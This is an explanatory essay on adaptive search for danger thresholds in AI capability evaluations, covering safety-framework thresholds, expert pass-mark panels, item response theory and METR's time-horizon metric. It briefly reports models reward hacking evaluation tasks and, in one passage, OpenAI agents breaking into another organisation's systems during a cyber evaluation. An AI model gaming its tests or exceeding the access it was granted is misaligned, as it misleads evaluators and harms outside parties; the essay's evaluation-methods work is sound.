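# Adaptive search for danger thresholds in AI capability evaluations

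## Why finding a danger threshold is a search problem

A dangerous capability evaluation tests whether an AI model can do something that could enable severe harm, such as carrying out a cyberattack without human help. AI developers, government institutes and independent nonprofits all run these tests, most of which are practical. *Dangerous Capability Evals* (Phuong, 2024) described the set that Google DeepMind was using at the time. In these tests, AI agents tried to solve hacking puzzles, persuade human volunteers to act against their own interests, and perform tasks that a self-sustaining AI would need to be able to do, such as building a product that people would pay for.

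*A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) notes that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have each published a safety framework with capability thresholds that trigger stronger security and deployment controls. A capability level written into a policy this way is a risk threshold. Evaluation results inform the decision whether to apply the stronger controls, so the evaluator needs to determine whether the model is above or below the threshold. Most AI benchmarks instead give the model a score.

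Estimating a model's capability and deciding whether it exceeds a threshold can require very different amounts of evidence. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a task's difficulty by how long a human expert takes to complete it. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) used this to define a model's 50% time horizon, which is the human completion time of tasks at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The estimate for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, but *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) reported a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That range is so wide that the estimate is of little use as a score. But if a hypothetical policy set its threshold at two hours, the whole interval would lie above it, so the model would clearly exceed the threshold and further testing would be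 unnecessary. If the threshold were 20 hours, the same data would not show whether the model exceeded it.

### Three meanings of "threshold"

People who write about AI risk use the word "threshold" for at least three things, and switching between these meanings causes much confusion.

One kind of threshold is the risk threshold, the line set in a policy. People choose it, and they usually define it in terms of harm rather than test results. For example, *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes OpenAI's "High" threshold, which covers capabilities that "significantly increase existing risk vectors for severe harm". That definition doesn't specify how many hacking puzzles a model would have to solve to reach the threshold.

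Another threshold is the difficulty at which a particular model starts to fail. This is a property of the model, and the time horizon is one way to express it. It doesn't show by itself whether the model is dangerous. A 12-hour time horizon on software tasks may be alarming or harmless, depending on what someone could do with a model that good at software.

"Threshold" can also mean the date when models cross the policy line. Phuong called the wait for that date the "time to trigger" and complained that very few people were working on how to measure it. Google DeepMind had also asked superforecasters, people with strong records of prediction, when leading models would reach its critical levels, and for some of those levels they answered 2025 or 2027. Such dates are uncertain because the capability measurements behind them are uncertain. Cotra estimated that time horizons doubled a little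 less than twice a year from 2019 through 2025. At that pace, the gap between 5.3 hours and 66 hours is about two years of progress.

An evaluation of a single model can use the model's successes and failures to judge where it stands relative to a policy threshold, but even a yes-or-no evaluation doesn't have to do this. Before the release of Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) asked whether using the model would dramatically accelerate AI research and development at Anthropic, and whether AI had already done so while the company was developing the model. Both questions are about crossing a line, but METR added that it had not set out to verify compliance with any specific threshold in Anthropic's policies.

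### Why nobody can test everything

A run is one attempt by a model at one task. For each run, an evaluator chooses the task (such as breaking into a simulated network or persuading a stranger), its difficulty, and the elicitation effort. Elicitation effort is what evaluators put into drawing out the model's best performance, through tools, prompts, repeated attempts, fine-tuning, or a higher limit on how much text the model can read and write.

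The effort put into elicitation can affect a test score as much as the choice of model does. Phuong reported that scores on most of Google DeepMind's tests rose by about 20% (10% on some of the persuasion measures) from Gemini 1.0 Ultra to Gemini 1.5 Pro, which followed within three months. Her team gained roughly another 30% within a few weeks of deliberate elicitation. If evaluators test every model in one standard set-up, a model may therefore score safely below the danger threshold only because nobody tried hard to elicit its capabilities.

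An evaluation might cover five kinds of skill, ten levels of difficulty, four tasks at each level and five levels of effort. Testing every combination six times, to average out luck, would take 6,000 runs. *Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) notes that single tasks in some agentic benchmarks, where a model works through many steps with tools, use hundreds of dollars' worth of tokens, the small chunks of text by which developers measure what a model reads and writes. At $200 each, the 6,000 runs would cost $1.2 million for one model. Some evaluations of leading models now need hundreds of millions of tokens, according to *Optimal stopping*, a post from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), where Pilditch works.

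METR typically takes at least one to two weeks to evaluate a model, according to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. The staff first get access to the model and learn how it behaves. They choose its scaffold, the software that gives the model tools and manages its steps, by trying it on a small development set of tasks. They then do six independent runs on each task in a separate, larger test set, about 1,000 runs in all. Afterward they check whether the model had enough tokens, and whether it got any of its successes by exploiting a flaw in a task or its scoring, which researchers call reward hacking. Several people review the suspicious runs.

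The runs should take only about a day. Much of the remaining time goes to broken infrastructure, faulty tasks and human checking, so halving the number of runs will not halve the calendar time. It does leave fewer transcripts to check and free money for harder tasks or more elicitation. Evaluators have little time in any case. METR had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days and used five tasks in its evaluation.

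### A ladder of tasks

METR's routine is a fixed test, in which the evaluators choose the tasks and the number of runs before they see any results. In an adaptive test, they use the results so far to decide what to run next and whether to stop.

A fixed test might have eleven difficulty levels, with tasks that take a human expert 1, 2, 4, 8, 15 and 30 minutes, then 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 hours. Running it six times at each level takes 66 runs. If the model almost always succeeds on tasks of up to 30 minutes, almost always fails on those of four hours or more, and gives mixed results at one and two hours, then 54 of the 66 runs go to levels where the outcome was hardly in doubt, and the evaluator finds the limit of the model's ability from the other twelve.

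An adaptive test might start in the middle, at 30 minutes. If the model succeeds, the evaluator jumps to four hours, and if it fails there, the evaluator drops back to one hour. By the third run, the search is already near the model's limit. People look up a word in a printed dictionary the same way, by opening it halfway and discarding the half that can't contain the word. If each result were certain, four runs would always be enough to place a model on an eleven-rung ladder. If the only question is whether the model has reached the eight-hour rung, the evaluator doesn't need to know whether its limit is one hour or two, and can use the remaining runs to check that the failures on longer tasks are real.

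Exams for people have used this approach since the 1970s. The US licensing exam for nurses, for example, is adaptive. In an adaptive exam designed only to pass or fail people, candidates far from the pass mark answer fewer questions than those close to it.

The evidence for AI models is newer and comes mostly from ordinary benchmarks. *Optimal stopping* introduced optstop, a tool that ends sampling once an estimate is precise enough. Pilditch tested it on public benchmarks of mathematics, science, general knowledge and writing, with about 2,000 planned runs in each of nine settings. Optstop would have avoided between 57% and 97% of those runs with almost no change in the scores. *Confident Rankings with Fewer Items* (2026) describes a method for ranking models that uses most of its questions to compare close competitors. With 2% of the full question budget, it produced a ranking that had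 a correlation of 0.75 with the true one, where 1 means the same order.

These savings are large, but neither experiment involved a dangerous capability or tested whether a model was above or below a threshold. AISI also acknowledges that the savings would be smaller if the original plan had fewer than 2,000 runs. A more basic obstacle is that methods that pick the most informative task usually need a bank of tasks whose difficulty has already been measured, and that bank may not exist for new or safety-critical tests.

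Fixed suites become less precise as models outgrow them. Cotra attributes the very wide interval for Claude Opus 4.6 to METR's nearly saturated suite, which had far fewer very long tasks than short and medium ones, and therefore few tasks near the edge of the model's ability. METR (2026) had already enlarged the suite from 170 tasks to 228 in January 2026. In March, METR (2026) reported that its results depended more and more on choices in the analysis. One correction lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and affected earlier models less. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) were warning in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that capabilities are getting harder to measure. METR's update that month added more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take humans far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows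 AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Adaptive testing can't replace that work, because it can't locate a threshold that lies beyond the suite's hardest tasks.

### Coin tosses, curves and errors

The dictionary method assumes that each answer is reliable. With AI models it often isn't, because the same model can solve a task on one attempt and fail it on the next. If a model solves a given hacking puzzle in 70% of attempts, each attempt is like tossing a coin that lands heads 70% of the time, so a single failure is weak evidence that the model can't solve the puzzle.

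An agent's chance of success varies from task to task, and on some tasks it always succeeds. METR found that an agent built on OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third of tasks that take a human 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. If an agent always solves a task, running it six times gives no more information than running it once. Trying six different tasks is therefore usually a better way to learn how a model does on tasks of that length in general than trying one task six times.

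A model's success curve gives its probability of success as a function of task difficulty, averaged over many tasks at each level. For example, a model might solve 95% of ten-minute tasks, 50% of two-hour tasks and 5% of day-long tasks. Its time horizon is then two hours, the task length at which the curve passes through 50%. Because the curve connects the levels, a run at one difficulty is also evidence about the others, so an evaluator can skip some levels.

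The evaluator also needs a way to keep count of what the results imply. Before a run, the probabilities that she assigns to the possible answers are her prior. Afterwards, the revised probabilities are her posterior, which then serves as the prior for the next run. Say that models above the line solve 70% of tasks at a certain difficulty and models below it solve 20%, and that she starts at 50–50. If the model succeeds on one such task, the probability that it is above the line becomes

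0.5 × 0.7 / (0.5 × 0.7 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.78.

A failure would have lowered the probability that the model is above the line to 0.27, and a second success would raise it to 0.92. If the model instead gets an easy task, which models above the line solve 99% of the time and models below it solve 95% of the time, a success raises the probability only from 0.50 to 0.51. A failure would lower it to 0.17, but only about three runs in a hundred should fail. Runs on the ladder were wasted for this reason, and also because successes are rare on tasks that are far too hard, where a failure changes the probability very little.

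Whatever counting rule the evaluator uses, she can make two kinds of error. A missed crossing is declaring a model below the threshold when it is above, and a false alarm is declaring it above when it is below. Suppose, as before, that a model above the threshold solves 70% of tasks and a model below it solves 20%. She gives the model one run on each of six tasks drawn at random and declares it above the threshold if it solves at least four. A model above the threshold will then be missed 26% of the time, and a model below it will cause a false alarm 2% of the time. Requiring three successes instead of four cuts missed crossings to 7% but raises false alarms to 10%. Changing the required number of successes reduces one error only by increasing the other, so she needs more runs to reduce both. With twelve tasks and six successes required, the rates are about 4% for missed crossings and 2%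 for false alarms.

The two errors also have different consequences. A developer pays for safeguards it didn't need after a false alarm, while a missed crossing means people can use a dangerous model without the safeguards the policy promised.

### The loop

Put together, these pieces make a procedure with five steps:

1. Set the pass mark, the test result that evaluators will treat as showing that the model has reached the risk threshold.
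2. Place the tasks on a scale of difficulty, so that a result on one task bears on the others.
3. Choose a run: which task, how hard, and with how much elicitation effort.
4. Update the posterior with the result.
5. Stop and give a verdict, or go back to step 3. A stopping rule, written before the first run, decides which.

A fixed test goes through steps 3 to 5 once, with all its runs in a single batch. An evaluator could instead wait for each result before choosing the next run. That would use the fewest runs, but when each run lasts for hours, it could easily take longer than METR's thousand simultaneous runs. A middle option is to start a few dozen runs at once, update on the results, and then choose the next few dozen.

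## Turning a risk threshold into a pass mark

An adaptive method can pick tasks near a risk threshold only if someone has decided where that threshold falls on the test. Safety frameworks mostly leave that decision to evaluators, who must turn a sentence or two about harm into a pass mark. A model that passes needs stronger safeguards.

### The thresholds in force

OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* sets a Critical threshold above its High one, for capabilities that could open new routes to severe harm. According to OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), a model can reach the Critical level for cyberattacks in two ways. It can find previously unknown flaws ("zero-days") of every severity in many well-defended critical systems and build working exploits for them, with no human involved. Or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack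 on well-defended targets from start to finish, given only a general goal. For biology, the framework rates a model High if it can meaningfully help novices make known biological or chemical threats, and Critical if it can, for instance, help an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. These definitions may change. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was revising its framework in August, after its agents had broken into another organisation's systems during a cyber evaluation.

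Google DeepMind calls its thresholds critical capability levels. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) sets the cyber level at "sufficient uplift with high impact cyber attacks for additional expected harm at severe scale". Uplift is the help a model gives an attacker, compared with a world without generative AI. The level for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons is worded similarly but concerns attackers with low to medium resources.

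Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and none for cyber. A model reaches the first if it can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make or obtain, and then use, weapons that could do catastrophic damage. The second covers novel weapons with consequences like those of COVID-19 or worse. A model reaches it if a well-funded team could use the model in place of a world-leading specialist, of whom there are perhaps hundreds.

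None of these definitions contains a test score. Anthropic admits that it cannot yet specify in advance which evaluations will decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. It stopped relying on prespecified tests in 2024 because, it said, they might miss new risks or be too cautious, and its best tests changed too often for the board to approve them beforehand. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes OpenAI's framework for containing almost nothing about the evaluations.

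Anthropic's reasons for flexibility are good, but evaluators who choose the pass mark after seeing the results can put it just above the model's score, perhaps without meaning to. An adaptive test also needs the mark from the start, because it uses the mark to choose what to run.

### From past attacks to a score

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes the company's cyber threshold in enough detail to show how a sentence in a policy becomes a test.

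The researchers began with harm scenarios, studying more than ten of the most damaging cyberattacks of the previous 15 years, including ransomware, state espionage and attacks on critical infrastructure. They split each attack into seven stages, from reconnaissance to the attacker's final objective, and asked one or two experts per attack what each stage had cost. They also estimated how much of each stage AI could foreseeably automate.

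The capability to look for was therefore the ability to make such attacks much cheaper. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026), from an industry body whose members include the leading AI developers, likewise advises companies to look for bottlenecks, the stages where help from AI would make the most difference. Suppose an attack costs $1 million, of which $600,000 goes on finding and exploiting a flaw. A model that did all the other stages for free would cut the cost by 40%. If evaluators decide that halving the cost would bring severe additional harm, no model can reach the threshold for this attack without taking over some of the exploit work. The test should therefore include exploit tasks, and a task about writing convincing phishing emails would add much less.

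The next step is to set proxy tasks, which stand in for attacks that nobody wants to carry out. Google DeepMind uses a "key skills" benchmark of challenges at the level of an experienced security professional, and uses the results to estimate how much money the model would save an attacker. Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of the 12 hard challenges in the benchmark's first version, but it solved none of the 13 in the second version from start to finish.

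The last step is to decide which levels the model has reached. Google DeepMind, for example, judged that Gemini 3 Pro had reached an early-warning mark for cyberattacks but not the critical level.

Every step in this chain rests on judgement, some of it from only one or two experts per attack. The two benchmark results also show how much depends on the choice of tasks, since the same model looks close to mastery on one set and incapable on the other. Thousands of extra runs on either set would not show which one is closer to the policy's threshold.

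### Ruling out and ruling in

A test can give strong evidence when a model fails and weak evidence when it passes, or the reverse. If a task requires something that every dangerous model must be able to do, failure is strong evidence that a model is below the risk threshold. Passing proves little, since many harmless models may pass too, so evaluators use such a task to rule danger out. To rule danger in, they use a task so close to the real harm that hardly any model below the threshold could do it. Passing is then strong evidence that the model is above the threshold, but failure may mean only that the task was harder than it needed to be.

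The table gives invented success rates for one task of each type and applies the same updating rule as before, starting from 50–50.

| Task | Success rate, models above the line | Success rate, models below the line | Probability of being above after a success | Probability of being above after a failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-out | 98% | 60% | 0.62 | 0.05 |
| Rule-in | 40% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.38 |

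Multiple-choice questions about biology are a typical rule-out test. Google DeepMind describes the knowledge they test as "necessary, but not sufficient" for helping someone cause harm. Gemini 3 Pro did significantly better than earlier models on one set of laboratory questions, so that test gave less reassurance than before. The company then looked at longer answers and had experts try to extract help beyond what they could find on the web. The answers were mostly accurate, but they lacked the detail and novelty that a poorly resourced attacker would need, and their main benefit was saving time. Google DeepMind concluded that the model was below its critical level.

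A rule-out verdict depends on the evaluators having tried hard enough. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) note that an attacker may put in much more effort than a company's own testers did. They therefore call it naive to conclude, solely because the testers can't cause even simulated harm with a model, that outsiders won't be able to cause real harm. Ruling in is less exposed to this problem, because one genuine success shows that the model can do the task, however little effort went into eliciting it.

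OpenAI's assessment of its Astra model moved from one type of evidence to the other. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out the Critical level for cyberattacks. It tightened security and paused internal work that did not meet the new requirements, without waiting for a final verdict, which came on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build exploits for known flaws. OpenAI worried that the model might have seen the answers in training (contamination), so it built a new version of the test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently, all in V8, the JavaScript engine in Google's Chrome browser. Astra did far better on these than its predecessor, and it found and used two zero-days during the test.

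Experts then tested Astra on a hardened browser and operating system, neither of which was much of a proxy. Astra found unknown flaws in both and combined them into working attacks. In one attack, opening a file in the browser was enough to let the attacker's code run commands on the computer. OpenAI concluded that Astra had reached the Critical level.

That account included no numerical pass mark. The policy requires exploits in "many" systems, and somebody had to judge that success against a browser and an operating system was enough. That judgement is easy to accept with results this strong. A model that exploited the browser but not the operating system would have been a harder case, and evaluators need to agree on a mark beforehand for cases like that.

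### Buffers and early warnings

Abstract thresholds are hard to test partly because the harms they describe have not yet happened. Shah and colleagues point out that developers have to decide how to prevent severe harms before seeing them occur, while the evidence is still unclear. Their approach maps each threshold to a measurable score on a set of tasks, but there is no record of past AI catastrophes to check the mapping against. In cyber, Google DeepMind could at least study past attacks by humans. For the risks of automating AI research, it set the levels by overall judgement and didn't try to model the harm in numbers, because the scenarios were too abstract and had no historical data.

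Developers respond by setting a second threshold below the critical level. Google DeepMind calls this an alert threshold and designs it to go off if a model might reach the critical level before the next full assessment. Suppose a company sets the critical level at 60% on some benchmark, expects scores to rise by up to 15 points before it tests again, and thinks its measurements could be 5 points too low. It would then set the alert threshold at 40%, leaving a safety buffer of 20 points between the two thresholds.

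An early alert matters most when safeguards must be in place before release. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the company's framework requires safeguards for a model with Astra's cyber capabilities even when only its own staff can use the model. A company that first tested such a model just before release would already have been breaking its own rules.

The right width for the buffer is mostly guesswork. In 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models at every sixfold increase in effective compute, which is training compute adjusted for better algorithms, and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Anthropic also used a sixfold buffer, but dropped it that October because it thought the science of evaluations was too immature to determine the right size. Any buffer also works only if progress has no big jumps. Shah and colleagues assume this for gradual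 increases in compute and research effort, but deliberately not for calendar time, because AI might speed up AI research. Their assumption supports a buffer measured in compute better than one measured in months, since fast progress can carry a model past the threshold before the months are up.

Another weakness of alert thresholds is that models can pass them and stay above them. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both reached the cyber alert threshold. Gemini 3.1 Pro was more capable than either but still below the critical level, according to the Google model card that ConductAtlas quotes. Once every new model reaches the alert threshold, evaluators learn nothing from the alert and need tasks closer to the critical level, such as the 13 that Gemini 3 Pro couldn't solve.

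Google DeepMind allows itself to move an alert threshold if a model reaches it while still far from the critical level. This is sensible, but it makes the results hard for outsiders to follow. Gemini 2.5 Deep Think reached the alert threshold for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and at first the company could not rule out that it had also reached the critical level. The company then revised its framework, and the later Gemini 3 Pro did not reach the alert threshold. Google DeepMind describes the new version as better calibrated to real-world harm. That may well be right, but outsiders can't easily tell whether the new mark is better calibrated or just more convenient unless the company also publishes how its older models score against it.

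The 2026 framework adds "tracked capability levels", which are risk thresholds for significant but not severe harm. A model that reaches one needs proportionate safeguards. These levels are distinct from alerts, though the two are easy to confuse.

### What an exam panel would do

Licensing boards have long had to turn a standard of safety into a pass mark in a similar way. For nurses, someone has to decide how many correct answers show that a candidate is safe to practise. Psychometricians, who study how to measure abilities with tests, usually ask a panel of experienced practitioners and follow a procedure for combining their opinions.

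In the Angoff method, which goes back to a 1971 description by the psychometrician William Angoff, panelists imagine a borderline candidate, only just good enough to pass. Each panelist estimates the probability that this candidate would answer each question correctly. The sum of a panelist's estimates is that panelist's pass mark, and the exam's pass mark is the average across the panel. Often the panelists then discuss their differences, look at how real candidates did, and estimate again.

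In the bookmark method, panelists get the questions in order of measured difficulty. Each panelist places a bookmark where the borderline candidate's chance of a correct answer drops below an agreed figure, often two-thirds. The ability that corresponds to that place on the difficulty scale becomes the pass mark. This suits adaptive testing better than an Angoff mark, which is a number of correct answers on a fixed set of questions, because two models will rarely get the same tasks in an adaptive test. Evaluators can compare a model with a point on the scale whichever tasks it attempted, but somebody must have measured the difficulty of the tasks first.

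None of the three companies' frameworks describes a panel like this, so this example is hypothetical. Five exploit developers read ten hacking tasks and imagine the weakest model that would still meet the policy's definition. One developer gives it a 90% chance of solving the easiest task, 80% for each of the next two, then 60%, 50%, 40%, 30%, 30%, 20% and 20%. Her pass mark is the sum of these chances, 5.0 tasks out of ten. Her colleagues' pass marks are 3.8, 4.6, 5.6 and 7.0, so the panel's average is 5.2. For biology, the panel would have to be smaller and carefully vetted, because a realistic task about making a weapon can itself be dangerous to share.

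The estimates would deserve less trust than a nursing panel's, because nursing examiners have worked with many barely competent nurses, but nobody has worked with a barely dangerous model. Nobody could check the mark later either by following up the models that fell just short, as a board could with nurses. Models' skills are also uneven. A human who can write a browser exploit can almost certainly do the easier tasks too, but a model may not be able to, so a panelist's sense of what is easy may not help much. Even with human candidates, people find it hard to estimate the probability of a correct answer to each question. In 1993, a panel of the US National Academy of Education criticised the use of the Angoff method in national school tests for that reason.

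A panel would still improve on unrecorded judgement. The experts would have to say what they think a borderline model looks like, and their answers would show how much they disagree.

### The charge of false precision

That disagreement supports a serious objection to searching for danger thresholds at all. If experts differ by three tasks out of ten about where the threshold falls, an elaborate search that places a model to within half a task is measuring precisely against an arbitrary line. On this view, evaluators should instead assess marginal risk, which is how much harm the model adds to what people can already do with other tools. If attackers can already download an equally capable model, even one far above the threshold may add little harm. A model slightly below the threshold may add a lot if no other available tool is nearly as capable.

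The companies accept part of this. When Google DeepMind decides whether a release is acceptable, it considers what other public models can do. If they are similarly capable and have few safeguards, it reasons that its own release probably adds little risk. Anthropic also allows arguments from marginal risk, with conditions. It promises to acknowledge when its models pose significant risks in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. If such an argument plays a major role in a decision to proceed, the company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report.

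Those conditions address the danger that, if every developer compares its new model with its rivals' latest ones, each release can look like a small step while the total risk keeps growing. Google DeepMind's definition of uplift helps because it uses a world without generative AI as the baseline, so the threshold doesn't move when a competitor releases a model. The company considers rivals' models only afterward, when it decides what to do about a model that has crossed the threshold, which seems the right order. Assessing marginal risk still requires a search, because an evaluator who wants to show that a model adds little to an existing one has to measure both, with the existing model's ability as the target.

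A more direct answer to the complaint about precision is to make the pass mark a range. In the imaginary panel, a model that solves three of the ten tasks is below every panelist's mark, and one that solves eight is above them all. For scores in between, the panelists' disagreement affects the decision. If the evaluator treats the five panelists as equally credible, a model that solves six tasks has an 80% chance of being above the line, and a model that solves four has a 20% chance. If she thinks a missed crossing is nine times as bad as a false alarm, she should ask for safeguards whenever the chance is above 10%, which it is for both models. Had all five panelists put the mark between 5.0 and 5.5, the model that solved four would not have needed safeguards.

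A range also shows when more testing is a waste of money. Suppose the estimate of how many of the ten tasks the model solves on average has a standard error of 0.5. The panelists' marks have a standard deviation of 1.2. If the two errors are independent, the uncertainty about the gap between the model and the line is

√(0.5² + 1.2²) = 1.30 tasks.

Four times as many runs would halve the standard error but reduce the total only to 1.23. At that point the evaluator would do better to spend the money on refining the pass mark, using a larger panel or a trial of how much the model helps real people, though such trials are expensive.

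## Putting tasks and models on one scale of difficulty

Both the bookmark method and adaptive testing need tasks of known difficulty, since three successes on hard tasks may show more ability than seven on easy ones. Psychometricians account for difficulty with item response theory, a family of formulas that give the probability of success based on a test taker's ability and a question's difficulty. They developed it in the 1950s and 1960s, and exams such as the GRE, a graduate school admissions test, use it today.

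### From a gap to a probability

The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the simplest of these formulas in 1960:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θ − b)))

Here P is the probability that a run succeeds, θ (theta) is the model's ability, b is the task's difficulty, and e is a constant, about 2.718. Ability and difficulty share a scale, and P depends only on the difference between them. When they are equal, P is 50%. Each extra point of ability multiplies the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure) by e.

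If a model has an ability of 1 and three hacking tasks have difficulties of −1, 1 and 2.5, then ability minus difficulty is 2, 0 and −1.5, and the model should solve the tasks 88%, 50% and 18% of the time. Adding 10 to every ability and every difficulty would not change these percentages, so researchers have to choose the zero point. Krsteski and Meyer (2026), in *Predicting Task Difficulty Without Rollouts*, set it at the average ability of the 497 AI agents in their data. Each agent was a model with a particular scaffold, so the ability score describes the combination, and better elicitation can raise it.

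In Rasch's formula, extra ability raises the odds of success equally on every task. Real tasks differ in this respect. The two-parameter formula, which Liu, Gala and colleagues (2026), in *BRIDGE*, apply to AI models, therefore gives each task a discrimination, a:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

When a is high, a task sharply separates models just above its difficulty from those just below. If a is 0, every model has a 50% chance of success, so the task can't measure ability. If a is 1 for every task, the formula is the same as Rasch's. The table applies both formulas to the three tasks, using invented discriminations, for two models with abilities of 1 and 2.

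| Task | b | a | Rasch, θ = 1 | Rasch, θ = 2 | Two-parameter, θ = 1 | Two-parameter, θ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guess a weak password | −1 | 0.5 | 88% | 95% | 73% | 82% |
| Exploit a known flaw | 1 | 2 | 50% | 73% | 50% | 88% |
| Find an unknown flaw | 2.5 | 1 | 18% | 38% | 18% | 38% |

Under the two-parameter formula, the task with the known flaw best distinguishes these two models, which matters when an evaluator chooses which task to run next. Multiple-choice tests need a third parameter for each question to account for guessing, since a model that guesses at random still gets about a quarter of four-option questions right.

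### Calibrating tasks on earlier models

To use either formula, an evaluator needs a difficulty value for each task. One way to get these values is calibration, in which the evaluator gives the tasks to many earlier models, records the successes and failures, and computes the abilities and difficulties that make those results most probable. Tasks that only strong models solve get high difficulties. The evaluator can then hold the difficulties fixed and estimate only a new model's ability.

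Calibration needs many results, but not a result for every model on every task. Liu and colleagues had results for 51% of the possible pairs of model and task. When they randomly deleted half of those results and calibrated again, the new difficulties had a correlation of 0.97 with the originals. This is reassuring for an old task bank with gaps in its records, but much less so for a new task, because random deletion still leaves most tasks with results from several models, while a new task has none.

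Krsteski and Meyer estimate that ten runs on each of 100 tasks would use about 100 million tokens. That is 1,000 runs, about as many as METR's fixed test of a model, so calibrating new tasks for a single evaluation would cancel any savings from an adaptive test. Calibration is worthwhile if evaluators reuse the tasks or already have results from earlier models.

The other problem, which money doesn't solve, is that the tasks nearest a danger threshold are often ones no model has solved. Suppose the best earlier model has an ability of 2 and every model fails a certain task. A difficulty of 6 explains those failures well, and a difficulty of 60 explains them slightly better, so the results set a lower bound on the difficulty but no upper bound. Liu and colleagues had this problem with Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles from professional-level competitions, and dropped every puzzle that no model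 had solved because the difficulties would have been unreliable. The 13 hard challenges that Gemini 3 Pro failed would be just as difficult to place unless some other model has solved a few of them. An impossible task, such as one with a missing file, also produces the same results as a very hard one.

Krsteski and Meyer tried to predict difficulty without running the tasks. They had one language model reason about each task description and measured, among other things, how uncertain other models were when predicting each token of the description and the reasoning. This used about 25 times fewer tokens than calibration. When the training data included other tasks from the same benchmarks, the predicted order of difficulty correlated at 0.40 with the calibrated order. For benchmarks left out of the training data, the correlation was 0.23. A new dangerous capability test is usually closer to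 the second case, so these predictions might serve as a first guess but are far too inaccurate for setting a pass mark.

### Timing people instead

Difficulty can instead be measured independently of AI results, most commonly by how long people take to complete a task. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks with the same instructions and tools as the AI agents. It then takes the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, so one hour and four hours average to two hours. This method works even for tasks that no existing model can complete.

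Measuring difficulty by human completion time requires people who can do the task and are willing to be timed. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically had about four human attempts per task, but had no valid human time for 29% of its tasks and used an expert's estimate for those. In a January 2026 note, METR acknowledged that the gaps are worst among the longer tasks, most of which nobody had completed under timed conditions.

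New dangerous tasks are likely to be even harder to place on the scale. Few people can write an exploit for a hardened browser, and those who can may need weeks. For some biological tasks, timing people would mean paying them to practise making a weapon. Evaluators also want to keep the tasks secret so that the answers don't end up in training data, but secrecy limits how many people and models can attempt them. As a result, the tasks that matter most for a threshold often have neither a calibrated difficulty nor a measured human time.

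An evaluator can combine methods that each cover only part of the task bank. Liu and colleagues calibrated METR's tasks and several other benchmarks together, then fitted a straight line between calibrated difficulty and the logarithm of human time on METR's tasks. The line accounted for 81% of the variation, and each extra point of difficulty corresponded to 2.26 times as much human time. A task three points harder than a ten-minute one should therefore take a person almost two hours. They then used the line to predict how long the first human team had taken to solve each Cybench puzzle, and 92% of the predictions were between half and double the actual time. The result is encouraging, and this is one of the few tests of such a scale on hacking tasks, but the test covers only puzzles that at least one model could solve.

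### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is a scale of this outside kind. METR takes each task's human time as given and fits the following curve to a model's results:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the time a human needs for the task, h is the model's 50% time horizon, and β (beta) is the slope, which controls how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Log h represents ability and log t represents difficulty. Because the scale is logarithmic, going from one hour to two is the same increase as going from ten hours to 20. The slope is a property of the AI model, whereas discrimination in the two-parameter formula is a property of the task.

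The suite has roughly 230 tasks in about 80 families of one to 20 similar tasks each. METR weights each task by one over the square root of its family's size, so a family of 16 counts as much as four unrelated tasks. METR then finds the h and β that make the model's results most probable.

The 50% horizon is h itself, because P is 50% when t equals h. For the 80% horizon, the evaluator finds the task length at which the same curve passes through 80%:

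80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

METR measured a 50% horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes for GPT-5 and an 80% horizon of 25 minutes, as forum user tdo (2025) noted in *tdko's Shortform*. These figures imply a slope of about 0.81, using natural logarithms. The slope and the 50% horizon determine the rest of the curve, on which GPT-5 should solve about 98% of one-minute tasks and 27% of eight-hour ones.

Both horizons therefore come from one curve, and METR warns against treating them as independent measurements. Better results on very hard tasks can lower the 80% horizon, because the curve has too few adjustable numbers to fit both ends separately. METR does not report a 99% horizon because measuring one would require around 300 highly varied tasks at each length, with far fewer than 1% of them faulty.

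### What happens when the analysis changes

In a March 2026 analysis of its own curve-fitting, METR used Claude Opus 4.6 as the main example. The model sometimes failed tasks that take people only a few minutes. METR altered the data so that the model succeeded at every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, even though the altered record was strictly better than the real one. Its 80% horizon almost doubled, to more than two hours.

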